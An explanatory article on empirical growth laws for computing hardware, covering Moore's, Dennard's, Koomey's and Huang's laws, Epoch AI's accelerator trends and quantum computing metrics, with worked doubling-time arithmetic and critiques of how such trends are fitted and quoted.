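# Empirical growth laws for AI chips and quantum computers, and how well they forecast

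## What a growth law for computing hardware says

A growth law is a rule for how fast a measured quantity improves over time. People fit it to past data rather than derive it from physics. The best known is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers, company heads and research groups have since proposed similar rules for AI chips and for quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of things like single atoms. The main proposals for AI chips are Huang's law and the trends fitted by the research group Epoch AI. The main ones for quantum computers are Rose's law, Neven's law, Schoelkopf's law and the doubling of quantum volume.

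People want such rules mostly for practical reasons. Ezratty (2023), in *Is there a “Moore's law” for quantum computing?*, mentions that investors and governments want to know when quantum computing will become a real business, and that security depends on when a quantum computer could break today's encryption.

The word "law" is a misnomer, as Ezratty also points out. A law of physics holds whenever its conditions are met, so one well-checked exception refutes it. A growth law summarizes the joint result of research, investment, competition and some luck. It can fail without any change in physics, and after a bad year its defenders can refit it with a gentler slope.

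Steady improvement is nevertheless common. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost records for 53 technologies and found that many get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. That percentage varies widely: solar modules have fallen in price by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, while coal, after inflation, costs about what it did in 1890. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) calls the general pattern "Generalized Moore's Law", with a separate rate for each field of technology. Predicting how fast a particular technology will improve therefore requires fitting a rate to data on that technology.

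### Doubling times and the straight-line fit

If a quantity starts at x₀ and has a doubling time of T years, then after t years it stands at

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T).

A quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41, each year. This is annual growth of 41 per cent, not 50 per cent, which would compound to a factor of 2.25 over two years. The quantity grows 32-fold in ten years and takes 6.64 years to grow tenfold. Epoch AI often gives growth rates in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, and in that form this rate is 0.151.

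Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth over a decade. People quote Moore's law with a doubling time of either 18 months or two years. Doubling every 18 months gives a factor of 1.59 a year and about 100 in a decade, which is about three times the gain from doubling every two years.

To estimate the doubling time from data, an analyst plots the logarithm of each measurement against time, which turns constant percentage growth into a straight line. The log-linear fit is the line that a standard regression finds by minimizing the sum of squared vertical errors. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time is 1 divided by the slope. Farmer and Lafond write the model as y = y₀ + μt + e, where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ the slope and e the random error in each period. Because the errors are on a logarithmic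 scale, a device at twice the trend counts as much as a device at half of it.

For each of the 12 quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined computing performance of the AI chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Its regression line through the logarithms of these ratios rises by about 0.576 doublings a year. On that line, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years (1/0.576) and grows by 49 per cent a year (2^0.576 = 1.49).

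Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a different growth rate. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold over those two and three-quarter years, or 40 per cent a year, which means it doubled every 2.1 years. The two estimates differ because performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then climbed steeply. Epoch resampled the data and refitted the line to get a 90 per cent range of 36 to 66 per cent for the growth rate. That range describes the average pace of the past three years. A prediction interval, which gives the range for a future value, is different and harder to estimate.

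### Three curves that start alike

A straight line on a logarithmic chart represents exponential growth, but a regression can fit a straight line to almost any data, so the fit alone doesn't show that growth is exponential. Two other curves could also describe the growth.

In doubly exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially. Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing’s Rise?* (2019) compares this with exponential growth using powers of 2. Exponential growth runs 2, 4, 8, 16, while doubly exponential growth runs 2^(2^1), 2^(2^2), 2^(2^3), 2^(2^4), which is 4, 16, 256, 65,536. Growth can also begin exponentially and then level off as it nears a ceiling.

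Doubly exponential growth is obvious in its textbook form but easy to miss in gentler forms. In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and double, or very nearly double, in the first year. The exponential quantity keeps doubling every year. The doubly exponential quantity goes through 10 per cent more doublings each year than the year before. The third quantity has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Levelling off |
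|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 69 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 63,000 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.7 billion | 970 |

On a logarithmic chart, the exponential series is straight, the doubly exponential one bends upwards and the levelling one bends downwards. Through year 3, though, the highest and lowest values are only about 25 per cent apart, and real hardware varies much more than that. According to Epoch AI's figures, AMD's MI325X has about two and a half times the peak 32-bit speed of Nvidia's B200, though both were released in 2024. An analyst with three years of such data could not tell the curves apart, but the choice between them changes the year-10 forecast by a factor of more than 100.

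Even a long record may not establish the shape of the growth curve. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computers over very long periods find growth somewhat faster than exponential, so Moore's law may be a fair approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

### The terms for AI chips

Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, mostly multiply large tables of numbers. An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted to do many of these multiplications at once. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images. Google designed its tensor processing unit (TPU) for neural networks from the start. Epoch AI's data set covers more than 180 accelerators. It includes a GPU or TPU if someone has trained a notable AI model on it or if a large cloud company rents it out for such work. It excludes the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers.

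The usual measure of an accelerator's speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a binary form of scientific notation. The figures come from manufacturers' specification sheets and give the chip's peak speed. In AI training, chips reach roughly 20 to 70 per cent of that peak, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

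A speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format, which is the way the chip stores each number. FP32 uses 32 bits per number and FP16 uses 16. INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits, so its speed is strictly in operations per second, not floating-point operations per second. Using fewer bits reduces precision, which neural networks tolerate well, and lets a chip fit more operations into the same area and move less data. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's B200 at 62 trillion operations per second in FP32, 2,200 trillion in 16-bit and 4,500 trillion in INT8, which is about 70 times the FP32 speed.

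Using fewer bits per number does not explain all of the speedup, since Nvidia also gives its short formats special circuits, called tensor cores, for multiplying tables of numbers. A trend line that begins with FP32 speeds and ends with INT8 speeds mixes improvements in the chips with a change of unit.

Using a single format avoids that problem, but the comparison can then depend on which format is chosen. The newer Blackwell Ultra has less than a twentieth of the B200's speed in INT8, though it is slightly faster in 16-bit. Epoch's performance-per-dollar series addresses this by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so two 8-bit operations count the same as one 16-bit operation.

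### The terms for quantum computers

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition, a mixture of both, until someone measures it. Qubits can also be entangled, which means they share a single state and have no independent ones. *Quantum Computing Explained*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains that two qubits can hold a superposition of four combinations of 0s and 1s, three can hold eight, and each further qubit doubles the number. Measurement at the end yields only a small amount of information, so this does not amount to trying every answer at once, and a quantum algorithm has to make sure that the information it yields is useful.

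A physical qubit is a single hardware unit, such as a trapped ion (a charged atom) or a tiny superconducting circuit. Most quantum computers work by applying gates, which are operations on one or two qubits at a time. Quantum annealers do not run sequences of gates, and they suit certain optimisation and physics problems.

Quantum gates fail far more often than an ordinary computer's operations, and two-qubit gates fail most often. Ransford, Allman and colleagues (2025), in *Helios*, measured the error rates of one- and two-qubit gates on a 98-ion Quantinuum machine. The rate was about 2.5 in 100,000 for one-qubit gates and about 8 in 10,000 for two-qubit gates, some thirty times higher, so two-qubit gate error is the more important figure to track. If errors occur independently, a run of 1,000 two-qubit gates is error-free less than half the time. NIST estimates that an ordinary computer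 makes about one error in a quintillion (10^18) calculations.

Coherence time is how long a qubit keeps its quantum state before something in its surroundings, such as a stray electric field or a small change in temperature, disturbs it. Coherence time is only useful when compared with how long a gate takes. Ions keep their states longer than superconducting circuits but compute more slowly.

Engineers can reduce errors by encoding the information of one qubit in a group of entangled physical qubits, so that a fault in one of them can be detected and often corrected. The encoded qubit, called a logical qubit, is more reliable than a physical one. The number of physical qubits needed depends on the code. *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (Dasu, DeCross and colleagues, 2026) reports encoding 48 logical qubits in 80 physical ones on Helios with a code that corrects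 errors, and 94 in 96 with a code that only detects them. Using small blocks of the error-detecting kind, the team reduced the error rate of logical gates to about 1 in 10,000, but had to discard the runs in which the code detected a fault. Progress is quick, and in November 2026 *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reported a failure rate of five in a million on Helios.

Logical qubits can perform worse than physical ones. Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, measured the largest random test computation that a machine can complete with acceptable accuracy. Helios completed 1,504 operations when running directly on its physical qubits, but only 40 with a simple code that uses seven physical qubits for each logical one. Proctor and colleagues chose that code for its simplicity, and other codes should do better.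 Long-run growth still has to come from error correction, because the error rate of physical qubits limits the size of a computation that runs on them directly. For this reason, they expect the growth of uncorrected machines to level off.

### What the analyst decides before fitting

Several choices shape a growth law before anyone fits a line, and the largest is what to measure. Qubit counts are easy to find but rank current machines badly. In a test by Proctor and colleagues, IBM's 156-qubit processor completed 204 operations and Google's 105-qubit Willow completed 216, while an older Quantinuum machine with 56 qubits completed 1,320. For AI chips, Epoch AI's 2023 study found that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years but memory capacity every four, so a growth law for them could have either doubling time.

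A growth law also depends on which devices it covers. A record series keeps only each new best value, so it can never fall and mediocre products don't affect it. An average over everything sold can fall, and mediocre products lower it. At the end of 2025, the best chip in Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar data, a Google TPU, offered about 2.6 times the average for that quarter's purchases. Sometimes the choice of devices has little effect on the growth rate. Epoch AI compared 47 accelerators with 1,948 general GPUs and found that the accelerators were faster but that both groups improved at nearly the same rate.

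The measured growth rate also depends on which years are included, especially in a short series. In Epoch's data, performance per dollar grew by 6 per cent a year in the 18 months to mid-2024. Over the next 18 months it grew at a rate close to doubling every year, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Both rates are correct, but 18 months is a weak basis for a growth law.

Computing power can grow at very different rates per chip, per dollar and in total. Epoch AI calculates that the speed of a single accelerator, in a fixed 16-bit format, has risen by 36 per cent a year. Performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent. The combined computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If each rate held for a decade, the gains would be about 22-fold, 54-fold and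 9,500-fold. The installed stock is a separate measure, because owners retire old chips and new ones may wait months for a data centre. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its growth at 2.6-fold in a year.

Much of the growth in the totals comes from customers spending more money, not from technical progress in the chips. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 leaves a factor of roughly 1.7 a year from the increased spending.

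## Moore's law: five data points and a forecast that held

Moore's law grew out of a question about cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, or chips, which are pieces of silicon that carry several transistors and other components. His short magazine article *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) was about how many components it made sense to put on one chip.

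A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it had, so each extra component lowered the cost per component. But larger circuits were more likely to contain a defect, which could ruin the whole chip. Beyond a certain number of components, the cost of ruined chips outweighed the saving. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

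He also plotted the component counts of five unnamed devices on a logarithmic scale and extended the line to 1975. More than fifty years later, *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts* (Laws, 2019) identified the devices from a sheet of Moore's notepaper that a colleague had kept. Four of the five fit the chart, and the device for 1963 is Laws's best guess. The counts below come from EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*.

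| Year | Fairchild device | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 |
| 1963 | Half shift register (probable) | 18 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop, which stores one bit | 34 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 |

A log-linear fit to these counts gives a doubling time of almost exactly one year. Moore forecast 65,000 components per chip for 1975, close to the 65,536 reached by doubling a single transistor every year for sixteen years from 1959. The single transistor was not an integrated circuit, but a line through the other four points still gives 68,000 for 1975.

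Moore based his forecast on engineering as well as the trend line. Engineers could already place components two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would fit on about a quarter of a square inch. Defects were the remaining obstacle, and he thought ordinary engineering effort would reduce them.

### The chips of 1975

Ten years later Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, reviewed the forecast in a conference talk, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). He put the growth since 1959 at roughly a doubling every year. His data point for 1975 was a 16,384-bit memory chip called a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores data as packets of electric charge and passes them along a row.

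That chip did not have 65,000 components. Tuomi's critical history *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) observes that Moore plotted it at about 32,000 and then calculated as if it had 64,000. Intel's more conventional 16,384-bit memory of the same year had a transistor and a capacitor for each bit, or about 33,000 components. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* accordingly counts nine doublings in the decade, not the ten Moore had forecast.

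Tuomi calls the 1965 forecast "in fact, wrong", while Mollick (2006), a historian of the law, calls it quite accurate. It was a good forecast of the largest chip. Moore expected roughly a thousandfold increase and the industry achieved about 500-fold, a doubling every 13 months instead of 12.

The forecast looks worse when judged by the chip with the cheapest components, the standard Moore set in 1965. Intel withdrew the CCD memory after a few months, so it probably never had the cheapest components. Tuomi suggests that sales volume better indicates when a chip was cheapest to make, and he would therefore date the 16,384-bit memory to about 1983. Growth from 58 components in 1965 to 33,000 in 1983 is a doubling every two years, half the forecast rate.

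Moore's 1975 chart also shows no chips from 1965 to 1968. Mollick found a later paper in which Moore explained that hardly any products in those years came close to the complexity that factories could achieve. The line would look much less regular if the chart included the actual products of those years. The chart therefore shows the complexity that manufacturing made possible, and most chips on sale fell well below it.

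### The revision to two years

In the 1975 talk, Moore split past growth into three parts. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area since 1959, and finer lines had let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these account for a 640-fold increase. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less silicon.

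Moore thought that chips could keep getting bigger and lines finer, but that clever design had little left to contribute. The CCD was already so tightly packed that better layouts could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow by the end of the decade to a doubling about every two years. His own figures imply slightly faster growth, since a 640-fold increase over 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

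The new rate proved right, though not quite for the reason Moore gave. According to Mollick, CCD memories failed commercially because natural background radiation corrupted their data. The last gains Moore expected from cleverness therefore never arrived, and growth slowed almost at once instead of around 1980. Chips after that had fewer components than he had projected, but the number per chip did double about every two years. He had expected several million components per chip by 1985. By about then, Intel had developed a one-million-bit memory chip, which has about two million components by the same way of counting.

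This was harder than his 1965 forecast because Moore had to predict a change of slope before it showed in the data. But he told Mollick that his position let him see a year or two further ahead than most people, and the last point on his 1965 chart was a product that Fairchild had not yet released.

### Tuomi's criticism

Tuomi argues that Moore's law "never was valid" and that people kept restating it until it fitted. Moore first said that the number of components on the cheapest chip doubled every year. By 1975 he was counting components on the most complex chip, and expected their number to double every two years. In the 1980s other people began to quote a doubling every 18 months, and in the 1990s they applied it to the power of processors and then to the computing power a dollar could buy.

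Anyone plotting the trend can also adjust it by choosing which chips to include and how to date them. Memory chips hold more transistors than processors do, so a chart that mixes them can show almost any slope. Each chip also has several plausible dates. The industry demonstrated a one-gigabit memory in 1997, introduced it in 1999 and expected volume production in 2003. If transistor counts double every two years, they grow eightfold in the six years between the first date and the last.

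Tuomi found no steady growth rate even among the processors of a single company, Intel. Their transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, then about every 33 months, and only every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Packaging explains part of the slowdown, because Intel put the fast cache memory in some of those models on separate chips, and the count excluded those chips' transistors. When Intel moved the cache onto the main chip of its Celeron processor in 1998, the count jumped from 7.5 million to 19 million within months.

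Mollick accepts much of this. He describes Moore's law as several different laws that replaced one another, and says Moore's 1975 wording was so vague that any doubling time near two years would have counted as a success. But he sees no sign that Moore tried to flatter his own record, and he finds that the law became more stable after the 1970s. For 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months.

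Tuomi's figures also support the 1975 version better than his conclusion suggests. Intel's first processor, the 4004, had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every two years would have produced 52 million by 2000, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million, about 20 per cent fewer. That is a small error for a 29-year technological forecast. Doubling every 18 months, a rate Moore never proposed, would have produced about 1.5 billion, so Tuomi's criticism of that version is decisive.

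### Transistor counts and costs up to 2026

Extending the same line from the 4004, with a doubling every two years, gives 214 billion transistors in 2024. Nvidia's B200, released that year, has 208 billion. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator of 2026 has 336 billion, which puts it about eight months behind the line. Two products picked from the top of the market are a weak test by themselves, but a fit to many processors gives a similar result. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) reports that transistor counts doubled every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006.

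The recent figures depend on what counts as a chip. The B200 is two pieces of silicon, called dies, joined in one package, because the machines that print chips can expose only about eight square centimetres at a time. Each die has 104 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion on the single die of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. In two years, the number of transistors per package grew 2.6-fold, but the number per die grew only 30 per cent. Tuomi's complaint about shifting definitions applies here too, since Moore wrote about components on one piece of silicon.

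Transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of area, had doubled roughly every two years on average since the early 2000s, but its growth has slowed at the leading edge. Ezratty cites the chipmaker TSMC's figure of up to 70 per cent more logic density for its "3 nm" process than for its "5 nm" process. TSMC's "2 nm" process, which entered volume production at the end of 2025, offers only about 15 per cent more density than 3 nm. Comparing the two figures somewhat exaggerates the slowdown, because the first is for logic circuits alone and the second is for a typical mixture of logic, memory and analogue circuits. Even so, a gain of 15 per cent in about three years is much slower than doubling every two years.

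The names of these processes don't help in judging progress. Ezratty explains that they label successive generations, and that no part of a "3 nm" transistor's layout measures three nanometres. The transistors are 20 to 40 nanometres across and are hardly shrinking any more. Manufacturers plan to increase density by stacking layers of transistors.

Moore's law has held up worst on cost. Moore's original argument was about cheap components, and Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as transistors doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Ezratty judged in 2023 that the real price of useful transistors was no longer falling quickly and might be rising, partly because complicated chips cost so much to design. The 2 nm process fits 15 per cent more transistors on each wafer than its predecessor, so the cost per transistor falls only if a finished wafer costs less than 15 per cent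 more. TSMC does not publish its prices, and trade-press estimates of the increase range from about 15 per cent to several times that. As of 2026, a transistor made with the newest process is probably no cheaper than one made with the process before it.

### Dennard scaling and its end

For about thirty years, packing more transistors onto a chip also made it faster without making it hotter. Robert Dennard's team at IBM explained how this could work in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974). They worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion.

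If chipmakers reduce every length in a transistor, and its voltage, to 0.7 of the original value, the transistor takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7). Its capacitance, the charge it has to move for each volt, falls to 0.7 of the original. The energy needed to switch it is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so that energy falls to about a third (0.7 × 0.7²). The transistor also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the chip's clock, which sets the pace of its operations, can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses about half the power, because it needs a third of the energy per switch but switches 1.4 times as often.

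Half the power in half the area means each square millimetre gives off the same heat as before. A chip of the same size could therefore have twice as many transistors and run them 1.4 times as fast on the same power. Moore had similarly remarked in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area. Designers came to rely on these gains, although actual chips followed the recipe only loosely, as Horowitz, Alon and colleagues acknowledge in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*.

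The recipe stopped working when voltages could no longer fall. A transistor needs a minimum voltage, the threshold, to switch on. Lowering the threshold lets more current leak through when the transistor is off, and this leakage heats the chip even when it is idle. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks and speeds up as before, the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

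Koomey places the end of Dennard scaling at about 2000 and Ezratty at 2006. Both dates fit a gradual breakdown centred on the middle of the decade. Manufacturers responded by putting several processor cores on a chip instead of making a single core faster. Heat also prevents many modern chips from running all their parts at full speed at once, a problem engineers call dark silicon.

### Koomey's law

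The energy efficiency of computers had its own growth law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. Koomey and colleagues collected the speed and power use of computers from 1946 to 2009 and calculated how many computations each could do per kilowatt-hour at full load. That number doubled every 1.57 years over the whole period.

The trend began before the microchip, with energy efficiency doubling every 1.35 years among vacuum-tube machines from 1946 to 1958. Among personal computers, it doubled every 1.52 years from 1975 to 2009. Koomey and colleagues thought this showed a long-term regularity of the industry, and they fully expected it to continue. Physical limits still seemed far off, since Richard Feynman had estimated in 1985 that a 100-billion-fold improvement was possible, and computers had achieved only about 40,000-fold by 2009.

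The trend had already slowed. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey says he went back to the 2011 data and found that efficiency had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000. He had not looked at those years separately before, and a single straight line through six decades had hidden almost a decade of slower growth at its end. New figures from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the slower trend, so the slowdown was unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

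Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD pointed out in Electronic Design in 2016 that this reduces the gain over a decade from about 100-fold to about 16-fold.

Koomey and Naffziger also proposed a different measure, efficiency in typical use, which accounts for the power a computer draws while idle. For AMD's notebook chips, it doubled every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016, close to the old pace. The measure is more relevant to laptops, which are idle most of the time, than to machines that compute around the clock. They expected the faster gains to run out once idle power was close to zero.

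### From counting components to forecasting speed

Moore forecast the number of components on a chip. The popular version of his law, that computers double in speed every 18 months, combines that forecast with Dennard scaling. According to Tuomi, a colleague of Moore's at Intel arrived at the 18-month figure by adding the effect of rising clock speeds to the two-year doubling of transistors. Moore later protested, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years".

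For a long time the popular version fit the record anyway. Koomey and colleagues found that the performance of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009. Clock speeds alone doubled nearly every 18 months from the late 1980s to 2002, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*. But the rule relied on voltages continuing to fall.

Clock speed then almost stopped rising. Intel was selling processors of about 3 GHz (three billion clock cycles a second) in 2002. Two years later it dropped its plans for a 4 GHz Pentium. Internet News' *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans* quotes a spokesman as saying that the company could make such a chip, but not easily in large numbers. By 2023, Ezratty notes, an Intel processor could reach 6 GHz, but on only two of its 24 cores at a time. Clock speed had therefore doubled once in about twenty years, while the old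 trend would have produced thirteen doublings.

One forecast from around the Pentium 4's launch was right about when smaller transistors would arrive but overestimated how fast the chips would run. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* noted that Intel's previous processor design had become almost nine times faster over its life, and expected the Pentium 4 to reach 8 to 10 GHz within five years, using a 0.07-micron process due in 2005. Intel introduced that process, under the name 65 nanometres, almost exactly on time, but the Pentium 4s it made with it ran at less than 4 GHz.

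## Huang's law: Nvidia's thousandfold gain in ten years

Single processor cores stopped getting much faster around 2004, but graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations side by side, kept speeding up. Huang's law is the claim that this rise is regular and faster than Moore's law. It is named after Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators. In its best-known version, the speed of a single Nvidia chip on AI work rose a thousandfold in ten years, or doubled every year.

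### How the claim changed

Huang made the original claim in March 2018, in his keynote at Nvidia's developer conference. He said that GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, while Moore's law gave only tenfold. Heney (2018), in *Power of AI is on display at GPU Technology Conference*, quotes him calling this "a supercharged law". A 25-fold gain in five years is a doubling every 13 months. Huang's tenfold figure assumes the popular version of Moore's law, in which performance doubles every 18 months. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of 5.7.

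IEEE Spectrum named the law after Huang in Perry's report on the keynote, *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law*. According to the report, Huang wanted people to count advances in architecture, interconnects, memory and algorithms as well as circuits on a chip. This definition is very broad. One of Huang's examples in 2018 was AlexNet, an image-recognition network that took six days to train on two GPUs in 2012. He said Nvidia's new DGX-2 server could train it in 18 minutes, about 500 times faster. But the DGX-2 contains 16 GPUs, so a factor of eight came from using more chips.

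In 2020 Christopher Mims, a columnist at the Wall Street Journal, narrowed the law to AI chips, writing that they "more than double in performance every two years". According to the same passage, reproduced in Slashdot's *Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law*, Nvidia's chips became 317 times faster at an important class of AI calculations between November 2012 and May 2020, more than doubling every year. Doubling every two years would have made them only 13 times faster.

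The figure of 317 came from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who has updated it several times. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, Dally (2022) still gave a gain of 317 times but rounded the period to eight years. At the Hot Chips engineering conference in August 2023, he extended the series to 1,000 times in ten years (Dally, 2023, *Hardware for Deep Learning*). In slides for a US National Academies workshop in November 2024, he raised it to 5,000 times in twelve years (Dally, 2024, *DL Efficiency Through Technology*), and he repeated that figure in a lecture in Singapore (Dally, 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*).

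These statements all describe the past. HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs* turned the 2023 version into a forecast of 1,000-fold gains every ten years. Dally did not forecast a rate in that talk, though Nvidia's own account of it, Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, reports that he was confident the law would continue.

### Dally's seven chips

The thousandfold claim rests on seven Nvidia chips.

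| Year | Chip | Trillion operations per second | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | K20X | 3.94 | 32-bit |
| 2015 | M40 | 6.84 | 32-bit |
| 2016 | P100 | 21.2 | 16-bit |
| 2017 | V100 | 125 | 16-bit, tensor cores |
| 2018 | Quadro RTX 8000 | 261 | 8-bit, tensor cores |
| 2020 | A100 | 1,248 | 8-bit, tensor cores, sparsity |
| 2022 | H100 | 4,000 | 8-bit, tensor cores, sparsity |

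The last figure is 1,015 times the first, which makes one doubling a year. A log-linear fit to all seven figures, using the years in the table, gives a doubling every 11 months. Speed rose by only 74 per cent between 2012 and 2015, but the V100 was almost six times as fast as the previous year's P100. With seven points this scattered, the prediction interval is wide.

Dally's chart labels its vertical axis as 8-bit integer operations, but it plots the first four chips at their 16-bit or 32-bit speeds. Dally acknowledges this change in units, and the same slides estimate how much of the gain came from it.

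### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Dally splits the gain into four factors that multiply to exactly 1,000: 16 for number formats, 12.5 for complex instructions, 2.5 for the manufacturing process and 2 for sparsity.

Shorter number formats contributed most. Nvidia designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, which need at least 32 bits, and neural networks had to use the same circuits. Shorter numbers take much less work to multiply, because long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the work to about a quarter, and halving it twice, from 32 bits to 8, cuts the work by a factor of about 16. The measured energy use in Dally's table falls by a similar factor, from 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying two 32-bit integers to 0.2 for two 8-bit ones.

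The factor for complex instructions comes from doing more arithmetic per instruction. Before a chip can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. In the older manufacturing process that Dally uses for comparison, this takes about 30 picojoules for any instruction. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition uses only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95 per cent of the instruction's energy goes on overhead.

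The V100 introduced an instruction, run on its tensor cores, that multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third. Each instruction performs 128 operations, using 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and 30 for overhead. This reduces the energy per operation from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, a 14-fold saving that is close to Dally's figure of 12.5.

Manufacturing contributed only a factor of 2.5, although Nvidia moved from a "28 nm" process to a "5 nm" one. Dally said in the Singapore lecture that he measured this factor by performance per watt. He also said that the spacing of the metal wires, which he thinks matters most, had shrunk by a factor of slightly less than three between the 28 nm and 4 nm processes.

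Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Many of a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are close to zero, and engineers can set them to exactly zero with little loss of accuracy. Exploiting the zeros is harder because they fall in irregular places, and keeping track of them can take more work than skipping them saves. Dally says he spent four or five years trying to make it work. The A100 solved the problem with a fixed pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. Engineers prune the network to fit the pattern, then retrain it so the remaining weights make up for the missing ones. The chip stores the non-zero weights with their positions and does half the multiplications.

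This breakdown leaves out power. Dally's slides list the 2012 chip at 300 watts and the H100 at 700, so speed per watt rose about 435-fold over the decade, less than half the thousandfold gain in speed.

### The gain without number formats and sparsity

Removing the factors of 16 and 2 leaves 12.5 × 2.5, or 31.25. That is 4.97 doublings in ten years, or about one every two years. By this calculation, Nvidia's chips improved at doing the same arithmetic about as fast as transistor counts grow under Moore's law. The rest of the thousandfold gain came from simplifying the arithmetic or reducing the amount of it.

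This calculation depends on the factor of 16, which is open to question. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's rated speed rather than quadrupling it. The P100 performs 10.6 trillion operations a second in 32-bit and 21.3 trillion in 16-bit. The A100, without sparsity, performs 312 trillion in 16-bit and 624 trillion in 8-bit. If number formats account for only these two doublings, their factor is 4, and the remaining gain is 125-fold, a doubling every 17 months.

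Comparing plain 32-bit speeds gives a much lower estimate. The K20X ran at 3.94 trillion operations a second and the B200 of 2024 runs at 62 trillion, a 16-fold gain in twelve years, or a doubling every three years. This understates the gain because it leaves out the tensor cores, where Nvidia put most of its effort. Dally's own factors give a result between the two estimates.

Measuring from 2017, when Nvidia already had tensor cores, avoids having to divide up the credit. The V100, released that year, performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity. Nvidia lists 160 exaflops in 16-bit for an installation of 40,000 Rubin accelerators, its 2026 model, or 4,000 trillion operations a second each. That is 32 times the V100, a doubling every 1.8 years. However, Rubin has two dies, and the gain per die is 16-fold, a doubling every 2.25 years. Epoch AI's trend for accelerators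 in a fixed 16-bit format is almost the same.

### Why the largest gains cannot be repeated

Going from 32 bits to 8 took two halvings, and Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell generation added a third by introducing a 4-bit format. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. A 4-bit number can take 16 different values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two.

The returns may already be shrinking. In his 2024 slides, Dally raises the factor for number formats from 16 to 32, so the step from 8 bits to 4 gave a factor of two, compared with the four he credits to each earlier halving. Nvidia also had to work to make 4 bits accurate enough. Each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so each number effectively takes 4.5 bits. The method also clips rare extreme values, so that the 16 available values can be closer together where most of the numbers lie. Dally estimates that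 the clipping makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

Dally expects to go well below 4 bits, and points out that some codes use less than one bit per symbol on average. Such codes would save memory, but they would help less with the arithmetic if the chip has to decode the numbers before multiplying them. He says that going from 32 bits to 16 "was really easy" and that the next step will be harder, though he still sees room for several doublings.

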